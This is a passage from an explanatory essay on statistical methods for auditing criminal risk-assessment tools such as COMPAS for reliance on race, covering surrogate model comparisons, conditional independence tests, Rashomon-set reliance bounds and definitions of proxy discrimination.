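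The tables don't include a significance test. The paper explains that the researchers used cross-validation (repeatedly fitting a model to four fifths of the data and checking it on the rest) to choose the settings for boosting and the support vector machine. It does not say whether the errors in the tables were measured on people left out of the fitting. If they weren't, some of the gain in the flexible models could come from fitting chance patterns in the data. Chance patterns cannot explain the linear result, because in a sample of 5,000 a useless variable would lower a linear model's RMSE by only about 0.01 percent.

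The researchers' comparison of models with and without age, which Northpointe criticised, is a baseline for judging how much race improves the models. Adding age to the four models for the general score lowered the RMSE by 0.003 to 0.006. The researchers took this as a sign that their curve had removed the effect of age. Adding race lowered the RMSE more, by 0.009 to 0.015. For the violent score, the gains from age and race were similar.

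### How large a gap a small gain allows

A small fall in RMSE can go with a sizeable gap between groups. For a linear surrogate, the two are related by

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{without}}^2 - \text{RMSE}_{\text{with}}^2 = \delta^2 \times v$$

Here δ is the race coefficient, in raw-score points, and *v* is the variance in race that the other variables cannot predict. If race is coded as 0 or 1, *v* is at most 0.25, and it reaches that value when the groups are the same size and the other variables do not help predict race.

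For the general score, the left side is 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125. With *v* at 0.25, δ is 0.22 points. If age and criminal history partly predict race, *v* is smaller and δ is larger. On the fitted age curve, 0.22 points is the difference between ages 24 and 28. The same calculation for the violent score gives 0.17 points.

These figures are rough because the file has more than two racial categories. The RMSE barely changes because scores vary so much among people of the same race, age and record that a gap of 0.22 points accounts for only 3.8 percent of the squared error. In a sample of 5,000, a coefficient that explained this much would still be about 14 standard errors from zero, so the comparison does not contradict ProPublica's finding of a significant race coefficient. Both analyses concern the same kind of gap, but ProPublica's coefficient measures its average size, while the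 RMSE comparison measures how much it helps to predict individual scores.

Rudin and colleagues hypothesize that the scores have "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are held constant, which is a more careful claim than the remark about accuracy suggests. "Weak" is fair if it means that race explains little of the variation in scores, but not if it means that the average gap is negligible.

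The conclusion also depends on whether the age curve is roughly right and whether the public records resemble the data COMPAS received. The researchers acknowledge that their records could be flawed, or that the sheriff's office might calculate the criminal history items differently. They doubt that their models were too simple, because such flexible methods should have fit the scores if the data were adequate.

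The comparison also cannot identify the source of the gap. Race partly substituted for the missing answers in the models, so we would expect a gain even if COMPAS gave weight to work and schooling and never received race. The small gain is some evidence that those answers do not create a very large racial gap among people with similar ages and records, though they could still matter a great deal to individual scores.

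### Arrests or charges

Northpointe's objection that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges instead of arrests matters because one arrest can lead to many charges. Of the people the researchers list as having surprisingly low violent scores, one had 24 prior arrests and 36 prior charges, and another had 7 arrests and 28 charges. The first record is about 30 percent longer than the second when measured by charges, but more than three times as long when measured by arrests.

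Rudin and colleagues had expected charges to give similar results, but the plots with arrests in their rejoinder were somewhat clearer. They then suggested that cleaner records might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history, though the researchers would still lack the answers on work, education and drugs.

If charges are a noisy measure of the arrests that COMPAS counts, a model that includes race can attribute part of the effect of criminal history to race, as in the earlier example of records with errors. Northpointe's correction would therefore probably make race less useful for predicting the scores, which would support the hypothesis of weak dependence. The rejoinder shows the new plots but does not use arrests to repeat the comparison with and without race, so the size of the change is unknown.

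### Why an accurate model without race does not clear a tool

The earlier tool rated people by whether they had a driving licence, but it looked as if it used race. It is just as easy to mistake a tool that uses race for one that uses licences. Suppose a tool uses only race, rating everyone in group A high and everyone in group B low. As before, 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have no licence. An outsider's model that leaves out race and predicts "high" for people without a licence and "low" for everyone else will match the tool's ratings for 90 percent of people, even though the tool doesn't use licences.

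Adding race raises the match to 100 percent, so comparing the two surrogates shows that this tool uses race. The comparison works because a licence is an imperfect guide to race. The outsider might instead have five features that each agree with race for 90 percent of people, with exceptions that are unrelated to one another. A majority vote of these features would match the tool for 99.1 percent of people. Adding race could then improve the match by less than one percentage point, even though the tool uses only race. In the formula for RMSE, δ is as large as it can be, but *v* is close to zero.

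The controls in the Broward file probably predict race much less well than these five features do, so adding race could improve the predictions there. A small improvement would tell an analyst less if the file also included neighbourhood, schooling and family background. Before interpreting a small improvement, the analyst should check how well the other variables predict race.

### A parallel from predictions of new arrests

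For an article in *Science Advances*, Dressel and Farid asked people recruited online to predict whether Broward defendants would reoffend. Some participants saw the defendant's race in a short description and others did not. Those who didn't see race were nearly as accurate as those who did, and in both groups the errors differed between Black and white defendants.

Participants who saw race may have used it in many of their predictions or in none. In either case, they could be as accurate as participants who didn't see race, because they could use race in place of other facts that predict arrests equally well. Determining whether they used race would require comparing their answers about the same defendant with and without it.

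The finding about people's overall accuracy has not held in every setting. equivant criticised the study for lacking an independent validation sample. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right.

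Rudin and colleagues also predicted new arrests with and without race, using models instead of people. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions.

| Model | Any new offence, without race | Any new offence, with race | Violent offence, without race | Violent offence, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.0 | 32.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Random forest | 32.1 | 31.8 | 16.5 | 16.1 |
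| Boosting | 31.2 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| Support vector machine | 30.6 | 31.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |

Adding race improved some models of new arrests and worsened others, whereas it improved every model of the COMPAS scores. This may be because the scores contain something related to race that adds little to the prediction of new arrests. But the contrast is only suggestive, because counting wrong predictions misses any improvement in a model's estimate of someone's risk that doesn't change its yes-or-no prediction.

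### Testing whether race matters given the controls

Comparing two RMSEs leaves the analyst to decide how small a gain counts as nothing. A formal test starts from a precise hypothesis, which is that the score *S* and race *R* are independent given the controls *W*:

$$P(S \mid R, W) = P(S \mid W)$$

Score and race are independent given age and record if, among people with the same age and record, scores have the same distribution in every racial group. For a tool that only gives high and low ratings, this condition is conditional statistical parity. For a numerical score, it is stricter than requiring equal averages. If everyone in one group scores 5, while half of another group scores 1 and half scores 9, the averages match but score and race are not independent.

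Shuffling race among all the people in the file and checking whether the surrogate gets worse could make a tool that used only age appear to use race. If the surrogate groups age into broad bands, race can improve its predictions because race is linked to age within each band. Shuffling breaks that link, so the surrogate can get worse even if the tool never used race.

The conditional randomisation test, which *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced, keeps that link. Applied to a risk tool, it has five steps:

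1. For each person, work out the probability of belonging to each racial group given the controls.
2. Choose a measure of how much race matters, such as its coefficient in a surrogate, and calculate it from the real data.
3. Draw an artificial race for each person using the probabilities from the first step, leaving scores and controls unchanged.
4. Calculate the same measure with the artificial race, and repeat the draw many times.
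5. See how often the artificial values are at least as large as the real one.

With *B* draws, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of artificial values at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

The earlier example with three ages shows why this helps. The tool used only age, but a surrogate with one broad age band gave race a coefficient of 0.388. The randomisation test keeps all the 26-year-olds in group A and all the 44-year-olds in group B, and randomly reassigns race only among the 34-year-olds, who are evenly split between the groups. The 34-year-olds all have the same score, so the artificial coefficients are also about 0.39. The real coefficient is similar to the artificial ones, so the test finds no evidence of a race effect despite the crude surrogate.

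If the tool also added 0.3 points for group A, the real coefficient would be 0.688. Redrawing race would mix higher-scoring and lower-scoring 34-year-olds in both artificial groups, so the coefficients would be about 0.54. In a reasonably large sample, the real coefficient would be clearly higher than these.

*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes this approach as assuming as much as possible about the covariates and as little as possible about the outcome. That suits an audit of a secret tool, because the analyst needs a good model of how race is related to age and criminal history but no theory of how the tool calculates scores. Nobody knows that relationship exactly for Broward, so the analyst would have to estimate it. If the estimates understated how closely race is tied to age, the artificial coefficients would be too small and the test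 could show a race effect for a tool that uses only age.

### Why every such test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this difficulty is unavoidable when controls are continuous (able to take any value in a range). If a test gives a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true relationship between the controls and the other variables, then it also detects real dependence at most 5 percent of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a race effect at random in one file out of 20.

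If the file records age to the second, probably no two people share an age. Some very jagged formula can then reproduce every score from age alone, including any gap between racial groups. The data cannot rule out this formula, so an analyst can reject it only by making the reasonable assumption that a tiny difference in age has little effect on the score.

The theorem does not apply when the controls take only a few values. The analyst can then test whether score and race are independent within each combination of values and pool the results. In their analysis of Broward, Rudin and colleagues rounded age down to whole years, and prior arrests are a count, so this test is possible in principle. But each added control leaves fewer people in each combination, and many combinations will contain only one racial group. The theorem also does not apply when the distribution of race given the controls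 is known, which the conditional randomisation test requires.

Shah and Peters propose a test with assumptions that are easier to judge. The analyst predicts race from the controls and separately predicts the score from the controls. For each person *i*, let *e* be the error in predicting race and *u* the error in predicting the score. With *n* people, the test statistic is

$$\text{GCM} = \sqrt{n} \times \frac{\text{average of } e_i u_i}{\text{standard deviation of } e_i u_i}$$

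The generalised covariance measure (GCM) predicts race and the score separately from the controls, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each person. If race and score are independent given the controls, these products should average about zero. An average more than roughly 2 standard errors from zero suggests dependence. Both predictions have to be fairly accurate, in the sense that the product of their mean squared errors in estimating the true averages given the controls must shrink faster than 1/*n* as the sample grows. The analyst can use any regression method that achieves this, including flexible ones that need no age bands.

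The GCM can miss effects that cancel out. If a tool adds a point for young members of group A and subtracts a point for older ones, the positive and negative products may average to zero. An analyst who suspects this could calculate the GCM separately for younger and older people.

Some tests also give false alarms in practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) simulates rankings, varying the direct influence of a protected attribute, such as race, and its association with the controls. The PDCOR method reported dependence in every setting except the one with neither influence nor association. The paper's own method, Condor, reported dependence when there was direct influence, but not when the controls contained all the information about the attribute. The paper treats this last result as correct because nothing about the attribute remains to test. A tool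 that used race directly would pass in that situation, just as the five features could almost hide the use of race.

Rejecting conditional independence also wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race. These methods can handle an age effect modeled with the wrong shape, but if questionnaire answers missing from the data create a racial gap in scores, then score and race are dependent given the available controls. A perfect test would detect that dependence even though the tool never receives race.

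### Whether the scores predict race better than new arrests

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests a different property, discriminant validity. A score has this property if it predicts what it is supposed to predict better than it predicts something it should not. For COMPAS, the test compares how well the score predicts a new arrest with how well it predicts whether the defendant is Black.

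The test first uses a set-aside group of people to convert the score into a probability of each outcome, a step called calibration. For everyone else, it measures the error in each probability with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. A statistical test then checks whether the losses tend to be larger for race than for new arrests. If they do, the score passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

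Coston first applied a version of the test with several permissible outcomes to models of success at law school. One model's training was designed to remove information about race. Its predictions correlated at 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. By these correlations, the model seemed to predict success better than it predicted race, but it did not pass the test (p ≈ 1).

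Coston argues that the correlations were misleading because they have no threshold for failure, don't control the error rate, and use uncalibrated predictions. About 93 percent of the people in the data were white, while about half had above-median first-year grades. Raw predictions of grades are therefore far from the right probabilities for race, even when they contain information about it, and the model would have passed without calibration.

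However, calibration can make a score appear to predict race better than grades when it predicts neither. Suppose 93 percent of people are white and a score contains no information about race or grades. The best calibrated prediction gives everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of having above-median grades. The log loss for race is 0.07 for each white person, while the log loss for grades is 0.69 for everyone, so the score appears to predict race better than grades for 93 percent of people.

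Coston's result for family income looks like an example of this. About 8 percent of people were in the top income category, and a plain logistic regression distinguished them from the rest barely better than chance. Yet after calibration, it predicted income with a lower loss than grades for 92 percent of people. The same regression contains a lot of information about race, since it would rank a random white person above a random non-white person 89 percent of the time. For the model trained to remove race, the failure may be due more to the small number of non-white people in the data, and the correlations may have been less misleading than Coston suggests.

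This problem is less serious for race in the COMPAS data, because Black defendants and people with a new arrest each make up roughly half of the file. The scores had a correlation of 0.36 with new arrests and 0.31 with being Black. The test gave a p-value of 0.0255, so COMPAS narrowly failed. The threshold for the smaller of the two p-values was 0.025 because Coston was also testing whether the scores merely identified people under 25. With race as the only hypothesis, COMPAS would have passed at the usual threshold of 0.05. Two tables in the paper's appendix list the comparison as a pass. COMPAS clearly failed the age test (p ≈ 1), but people under 25 are a minority in the file, so that result may partly reflect the same problem as the income result.

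Neither result shows much about whether a tool uses race directly. A tool could add a few points for race and still predict new arrests much better than it predicts race. The tool that checks only for driving licences never receives race, but its ratings match race for 90 percent of people, so it would pass only if licences predicted new arrests even better than they predict race.

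## Bounding how much any well-fitting model relies on race

Comparing surrogate models with and without race shows whether an outsider needs race to predict the scores. But even if one model predicts the scores well without race, another that predicts them equally well can rely heavily on it, and the tool's formula could resemble either model.

Suppose an outsider knows the race, licence status and rating of 1,000 people:

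| | People | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no licence | 450 | 405 |
| Group A, licence | 50 | 20 |
| Group B, no licence | 50 | 30 |
| Group B, licence | 450 | 45 |

A tool that uses licences and race could produce these ratings. So could a tool that uses licences and an answer the outsider can't see, if that answer is more common in group A.

There are 16 possible rules for predicting a high or low rating from these two facts. The rule "no licence means high" is wrong for 13 percent of people, and the rule "group A means high" is wrong for 15 percent. An analyst who fitted only one of them would be misled about how much race could matter.

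Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore study all the models of a chosen kind that predict almost as well as a reference model. They call this collection the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. If *F* is the chosen class of models and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate, the set is

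$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : \text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

### Three measures of reliance

**Model reliance** describes a single model. The analyst shuffles race among the people in the file, leaves everything else alone, and checks how much worse the model predicts:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ after shuffling race}}{\text{original error of } f}$$

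A value of 1 means the model does not rely on race for its accuracy, and a value of 2 means shuffling race doubles its error. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so Fisher and colleagues average the error over every possible pairing of one person's race with another person's remaining data.

To measure **conditional model reliance**, the analyst shuffles race only among people who are alike on the other variables, which here means people with the same licence status. The table gives both measures for the four rules that fit well. The other 12 rules are wrong about at least 49 percent of people.

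| Rule for predicting a high rating | Original error | Error after shuffling | Model reliance | Conditional model reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 13% | 13% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group A and no licence | 14% | 31.5% | 2.25 | 1.19 |
| Group A or no licence | 14% | 31.5% | 2.25 | 1.19 |
| Group A | 15% | 50% | 3.33 | 1.36 |

**Model class reliance** is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the analyst tolerates 10 percent more error than the best rule makes, the cut-off is an error rate of 14.3 percent. Three rules qualify, and the range runs from 1.00 to 2.25. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the rule based only on race also qualifies, and the range extends to 3.33.

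Refitting without race gives a different answer from all of these. The best of the 16 rules uses only licences, so removing race leaves the error unchanged and the ratio of errors is exactly 1. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance because it compares two models produced by the same fitting procedure. The earlier comparison by Rudin and colleagues was of this kind. Algorithm reliance shows whether good predictions require race, whereas the top of the model class reliance range shows how much a good model could use it.

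### Shuffling correlated variables

Only 50 people in group A have a licence. After an ordinary shuffle, about 250 do, because shuffling breaks the link between race and licences. Part of the measured reliance then comes from predictions about people who are rare in the real data. Shuffling other variables can produce absurd cases. For example, shuffling age alone in the Broward file could produce a 19-year-old with 25 prior offences, and a surrogate's prediction for such a person would be little more than a guess.

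Conditional shuffling avoids this by keeping the real combinations of variables. It serves the same purpose as redrawing race from the controls in the conditional randomisation test. But if the file records exact ages and long criminal histories, few people match on everything, leaving few pairs to exchange. An analyst can instead weight each pair by how likely the new combination is, but that requires a good estimate of how race depends on the other variables.

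Fisher and colleagues also suggest predicting the shuffled variable from the others and exchanging only the prediction errors, which they assume are unrelated to the other variables. This method is poorly suited to race coded as 0 or 1, because the errors are necessarily smaller where the other variables predict race well, and exchanging them produces fractional values of race.

Conditional reliance can also make a model that uses race appear to rely on it very little. The last rule in the table uses only race, yet its conditional reliance is just 1.36 because licences carry most of the same information. If licences matched race perfectly, its conditional reliance would be 1.

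### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied ordinary model reliance to the COMPAS violent score, using 3,373 Broward defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. They divided the variables into "admissible" (age, number of priors, and whether the current charge was a felony) and "inadmissible" (race and sex), though they acknowledge that priors are hard to classify. They shuffled each group as a block, so nobody received one person's age and another person's record.

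Their models were kernel regressions, which predict a person's score from how closely that person resembles each of a set of reference people:

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i\, k(x, d_i)$$

Here μ is the average score, *dᵢ* is a reference person, *k* measures similarity, and αᵢ is the weight on that person. The model can fit curves and interactions without age bands, and a limit on the weights keeps it from becoming too jagged. The researchers used 500 people to choose the settings and fit a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They counted a model as well-fitting if its squared error was at most about 10 percent above the reference model's.

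This class contains infinitely many models, so they could not check each one. Instead, they calculated limits that no model in the set can cross. Let *e* be a model's original error and *eₛ* its error after shuffling. For a chosen number γ, let *h* be the smallest value of γ*e* + *eₛ* in the whole class. If *h* is not negative, every model with an error of at most *e*_max satisfies

$$\frac{e_s}{e} \geq \frac{h}{e} - \gamma \geq \frac{h}{e_{\max}} - \gamma$$

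A computer can try different values of γ to find the highest such floor. A similar calculation gives a ceiling.

| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Range in the Rashomon set | 95% interval | Error ratio after refitting without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 | 0.94 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 | 1.87 |

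At least one model in the set therefore predicts the violent score well without race or sex. Shuffling race and sex raises the squared error of any model in the set by at most 56 percent. The ratio of 0.94 means that the model refitted without race and sex predicted slightly better on the held-out people, probably because the two extra variables gave a model trained on 500 people more chance patterns to fit.

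Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role, and possibly none, and matter less than the admissible variables. The two ranges support this because they don't overlap, although their 95 percent intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73. The true importance of the admissible variables may be higher than the table suggests, because no model in the class can have a reliance on them above 3.61, however badly it predicts.

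The results do not separate race from sex. In ProPublica's regression for the violent score, the coefficient for sex was slightly larger than the one for race, so sex could account for much of the range.

### How large a modest role could be

A ratio of errors is hard to picture as a difference in scores. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Fisher and colleagues' formula for reliance simplifies to

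$$MR = 1 + \frac{2\delta^2\, \text{Var}(R)}{\text{squared error}}$$

where δ is the race coefficient in points and Var(*R*) is the variance of race, which is 0.25 when the groups are the same size. If race alone were responsible for a reliance of 1.56, δ would be about 1.06 times the model's typical error. With a typical error of 2 points, about what Tan and colleagues' surrogates achieved for the general score, that would be a racial gap of roughly 2 points on the ten-point scale. The reference model's reliance of 1.09 would correspond to a gap of less than 1 point.

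These conversions are rough because the models in the study were not linear. But they show that even if race and sex make only a "modest" contribution to accuracy, the gap in scores at the top of the range could be large enough to move many people from a low rating to a medium one.

### The choice of tolerance

The 10 percent tolerance is a judgement. A looser one admits more models, so the range can only widen or stay the same.

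The study's tolerance is also much looser than an ordinary confidence interval. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Coker and others that a profile likelihood interval, a standard kind of confidence interval, is a range over a Rashomon set. In the textbook case, where the class contains the true model and its errors follow a normal distribution with known variance, a 95 percent interval based on 2,873 people would admit models with at most about 0.13 percent more squared error than the best one, and the study's tolerance is about 75 times that.

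A statistically significant gain in accuracy can be far smaller than 10 percent, which explains how ProPublica could find a highly significant race coefficient for the violent score while Fisher and colleagues found good models of the same score that ignore race. The loose tolerance is reasonable because none of the models is COMPAS, and the best-fitting surrogate may resemble the tool less than one that fits slightly worse.

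### What has to be true of COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the file. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS is a kernel regression. If it holds, the range contains the value for COMPAS.

They tested how well this idea works when the models have the wrong form by simulating outcomes from a curved relationship and analyzing them with straight-line models. With moderate curvature, the resulting intervals still contained the true reliance at least 95 percent of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals were starting to fail. This was partly because the new intervals were two to four times as wide. With more curvature, both methods failed, usually because no well-fitting straight-line model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made the failures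 worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

For COMPAS, the assumption about missing proxies is the hardest to accept. Suppose a tool gives 2 points to people without a job and 0 to everyone else. Two racial groups are the same size, and 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have no job. The file records race but not employment. The best surrogate predicts 1.2 points for group A and 0.8 for group B, and its reliance on race is 1.08. With a 10 percent tolerance, a surrogate based on race can have a reliance of at most 1.19.

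Yet the tool's scores depend entirely on employment, which is a proxy for race under Fisher and colleagues' definition because the two are statistically associated. The upper bound on reliance on race is low because race is a poor substitute for employment, and it does not measure how heavily the tool weights employment.

The ratio is also undefined for COMPAS itself, because a tool predicts its own scores without error and so its original error is zero. The assumption makes more sense if it is about the average COMPAS score of people with the same recorded characteristics. The range then limits how much race and sex can add to a prediction of the scores, including what they add by standing in for missing answers. The range is useful evidence about a residual race effect, but it doesn't limit how much COMPAS uses answers about work or schooling.

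### Allowing for variables nobody recorded

In a later paper, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and colleagues (2025) write that existing methods based on Rashomon sets are not valid when important variables may be missing. Their method, UNIVERSE, estimates how important a variable would be in the best model if every relevant variable were available. Applying it to race in a tool's ratings would come close to testing whether the tool uses race directly.

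The relationship between the recorded facts and the outcome can differ for each value of the missing variable. The analyst sets an upper limit on the error that any of these relationships could have when predicting outcomes for the whole population, then includes every model with an error below that limit. UNIVERSE also adds margins for sampling error and for differences between the groups that the missing variable defines.

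Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including one of 6,907 people from the COMPAS file. They replaced the real outcomes with predictions from two decision trees, each used for half the people, and hid which half each person was in. The intervals contained the true importance at least the intended 80 percent of the time, but only with all the adjustments. They gave the method the correct limits, which an auditor of COMPAS would have to guess.

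In a study of loan repayment, an external credit score was important to every near-best model. The best of these models was wrong 29 percent of the time. Raising the permitted error to 32 percent admitted a model that did not rely on the credit score at all.

Allowing for a missing variable can make the bound too loose to be informative. In the employment example, the hidden relationships are "everyone scores 2" and "everyone scores 0". Each has a mean squared error of 2 in the whole population, while the best surrogate has 0.96. Setting the error limit at 2 to include them would also admit a surrogate with a racial gap of 2.4 points, although the tool's scores differ by at most 2. UNIVERSE currently handles only classification, so an auditor would have to apply it to low and high ratings instead of the ten-point score.

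### Disagreement about two defendants

Model reliance averages over everyone in the file. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) instead asked how models that fit well explain the difference in scores between two people from ProPublica's article. Robert Cannon, a 22-year-old Black man with no priors and a misdemeanor charge, had a general score of 6. James Rivelli, a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a felony charge, had a score of 3.

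The researchers fitted kernel regressions to the general scores, using the same variables as Fisher and colleagues plus juvenile misdemeanors and felonies. The models predicted 4.9 for Cannon and 2.5 for Rivelli. They then used integrated gradients to divide this difference among the variables. This method moves in small steps from Rivelli's characteristics to Cannon's and adds up how much each variable changes the prediction at each step.

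In the best model, Cannon's age and race both raised his predicted score relative to Rivelli's, while his lack of priors and his misdemeanor charge lowered it. Laberge and colleagues then considered every model whose fitting criterion (squared error plus a penalty for complexity) was at most 2 percent worse than the best model's. In some of these models, being Black lowered Cannon's predicted score. In all the models they considered, his age raised it and was the most important variable.

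So even a small tolerance leaves the direction of the race effect uncertain for this pair, while the importance of age is much more secure. Models with opposite signs exist, but that does not make the two signs equally likely. The method's path between the two men also includes people who could not exist, because race is coded as 0 or 1 and the path covers every value in between. Laberge and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept and warn against treating it as fact about COMPAS.

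### Rashomon sets in fairness audits

A Rashomon set is informative about a tool only if its models predict the tool's scores. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls ProPublica's conclusion unwarranted because other models might explain the COMPAS scores well without race. But the paper's models predict whether 7,214 Broward defendants reoffended, not their COMPAS scores. It finds good logistic models and decision trees that do not rely on race, and finds that race tends to be important only in models where criminal history is not.

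Recent work often uses Rashomon sets to examine whether an agency could have chosen a fairer model without losing accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) develops methods for sampling models from a Rashomon set, finding the fairest ones, and calculating how likely a person's prediction is to change from one model to another.

Singh and Castillo (2026) applied this approach to RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They built simple scoring models to predict whether people would return to prison, and searched for ones with smaller differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Allowing the error to rise by one percentage point on the training data let them reduce the largest difference to 5 percentage points among people released in 2019.

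Their search also shows how little a model's predictions reveal about its formula. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates. Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent, but their weights on individual items varied widely. Someone who saw only one model's predictions could reproduce most of them with another model and still be wrong about which items mattered in the first.

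## Running the tool on altered inputs

An auditor who can run a risk tool has less need for surrogate models, because the auditor can change one input, run the tool again and see whether the score changes. Few outsiders can do this. Tan and colleagues note that companies often do not give auditors unrestricted access to proprietary risk tools. Most research on such tests therefore uses models the researchers trained, not tools like COMPAS.

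### Changing only race

If race is one of the tool's inputs, the auditor can enter the same person twice and change only race. A different score proves that the tool used race directly in scoring that person, but an identical score proves only that race made no difference in that case. For example, a tool might add a point for race only when the defendant is under 21 and faces a felony charge. An auditor who tested 200 older defendants would miss that rule but would find it by reading the code.

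Testing needs more care when a tool involves chance. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) gives an example that works like a coin toss. On heads the tool rates group A high and group B low, and on tails it does the reverse. If the coin is held fixed, swapping a person's race always changes the rating. But over many runs, each person gets a high rating half the time whatever their race, so an auditor who cannot control the coin will find no difference between the groups.

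Changing only a person's recorded race does not detect proxies for race. A lender in a segregated city could drop race from its program, rely on postcodes instead, and pass this test for every applicant.

### Looking for proxies inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use for an auditor who can read the code. A program has proxy use of race if some part of it is both associated with race and influential on the output, each above a chosen threshold. A part can be a single input or any intermediate calculation. If *U* is the result of that part and *R* is race, then

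$$\text{association} = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid R) + H(R \mid U)}{H(U, R)}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*U* | *R*) is the uncertainty about *U* that remains once race is known. The association is 0 when *U* and race are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the part's result for one random person with its result for another, leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. The influence is the chance that this changes the output.

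Suppose 1,000 people live in a town with two districts, each with old and new housing:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| East, old housing | 225 | 25 |
| East, new housing | 25 | 225 |
| West, old housing | 25 | 225 |
| West, new housing | 225 | 25 |

Half of each group lives in the east, and half of each group lives in old housing, so neither fact alone helps anyone guess a person's race. Someone who knows both can guess correctly 90 percent of the time.

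A tool rates people with this decision tree:

1. Anyone with three or more prior arrests is high risk.
2. Among the rest, people in the east are high risk if their housing is old and low risk if it is new.
3. People in the west are high risk if their housing is new and low risk if it is old.

Forty percent of people have three or more prior arrests, and the share is the same in every row of the table.

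| Part of the tree | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more arrests | 0 | 0.24 |
| District | 0 | 0.30 |
| Housing | 0 | 0.30 |
| Steps 2 and 3 together | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Whole tree | 0.13 | 0.42 |

With thresholds of 0.2 for association and 0.1 for influence, steps 2 and 3 together count as a proxy. No single input meets both thresholds, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would miss the proxy.

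The arrest rule influences the rating but has no association with race, so it can't be a proxy for race. Now suppose a program computes the same combination of district and housing, stores it for a report and never uses it in the rating. The combination has an association of 0.36 with race and an influence of zero on the rating. If this counted as proxy use, so would almost every program with many inputs, because large files nearly always contain enough information to predict race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls this the difference between the capacity to act as a proxy and actual proxy use.

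A tool can also take an input that reveals race but use only a part of it that does not. If the program received the four areas as a single code and gave everyone in old housing a high rating, the code would predict race even though the rating would not. Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions to avoid flagging such programs.

That choice can make the association weak even when the score reveals race perfectly. Suppose a tool gives a different score to each of 100 equally large neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood contains only one of two racial groups, with 50 neighbourhoods per group. Knowing someone's race still leaves 50 possible neighbourhoods, so the association is only 0.15. Tschantz gives a similar example of a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, where a locker number reveals a person's sex but is a weak proxy by this measure.

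### Why the verdict depends on the code

Under the definition used by Datta and colleagues, a tool can contain a proxy for race even when its output shows no racial gap. In one of their examples, a bank uses postcodes to offer loans to white applicants, then hides the pattern by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. The outcome is unrelated to race, but the postcode test inside the program is a strong proxy for it.

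They looked for something similar in the promotion rule behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. With so few people, chance could explain differences this small. Their example from income data is clearer. After they removed gender from the data, they trained a decision tree that split first on relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife".

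Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions that seem reasonable:

- Using race itself counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from other inputs doesn't remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program whose inputs are all unrelated to race has no proxy use.

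Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use therefore depends on how someone wrote the program. Suppose one program outputs the number of prior arrests, and another starts with that number, adds a point for people in areas where mostly group A lives, and then subtracts the same point. Each person gets the same score from both programs, but only the second has proxy use. A developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the code, a case that Datta and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

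A calculation can pass both thresholds without being wrongful. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, whose result is associated with race and ought to influence the diagnosis. Datta and colleagues let human experts decide whether a calculation is wrongful. Those experts might, for instance, accept unemployment as a reason to refuse credit.

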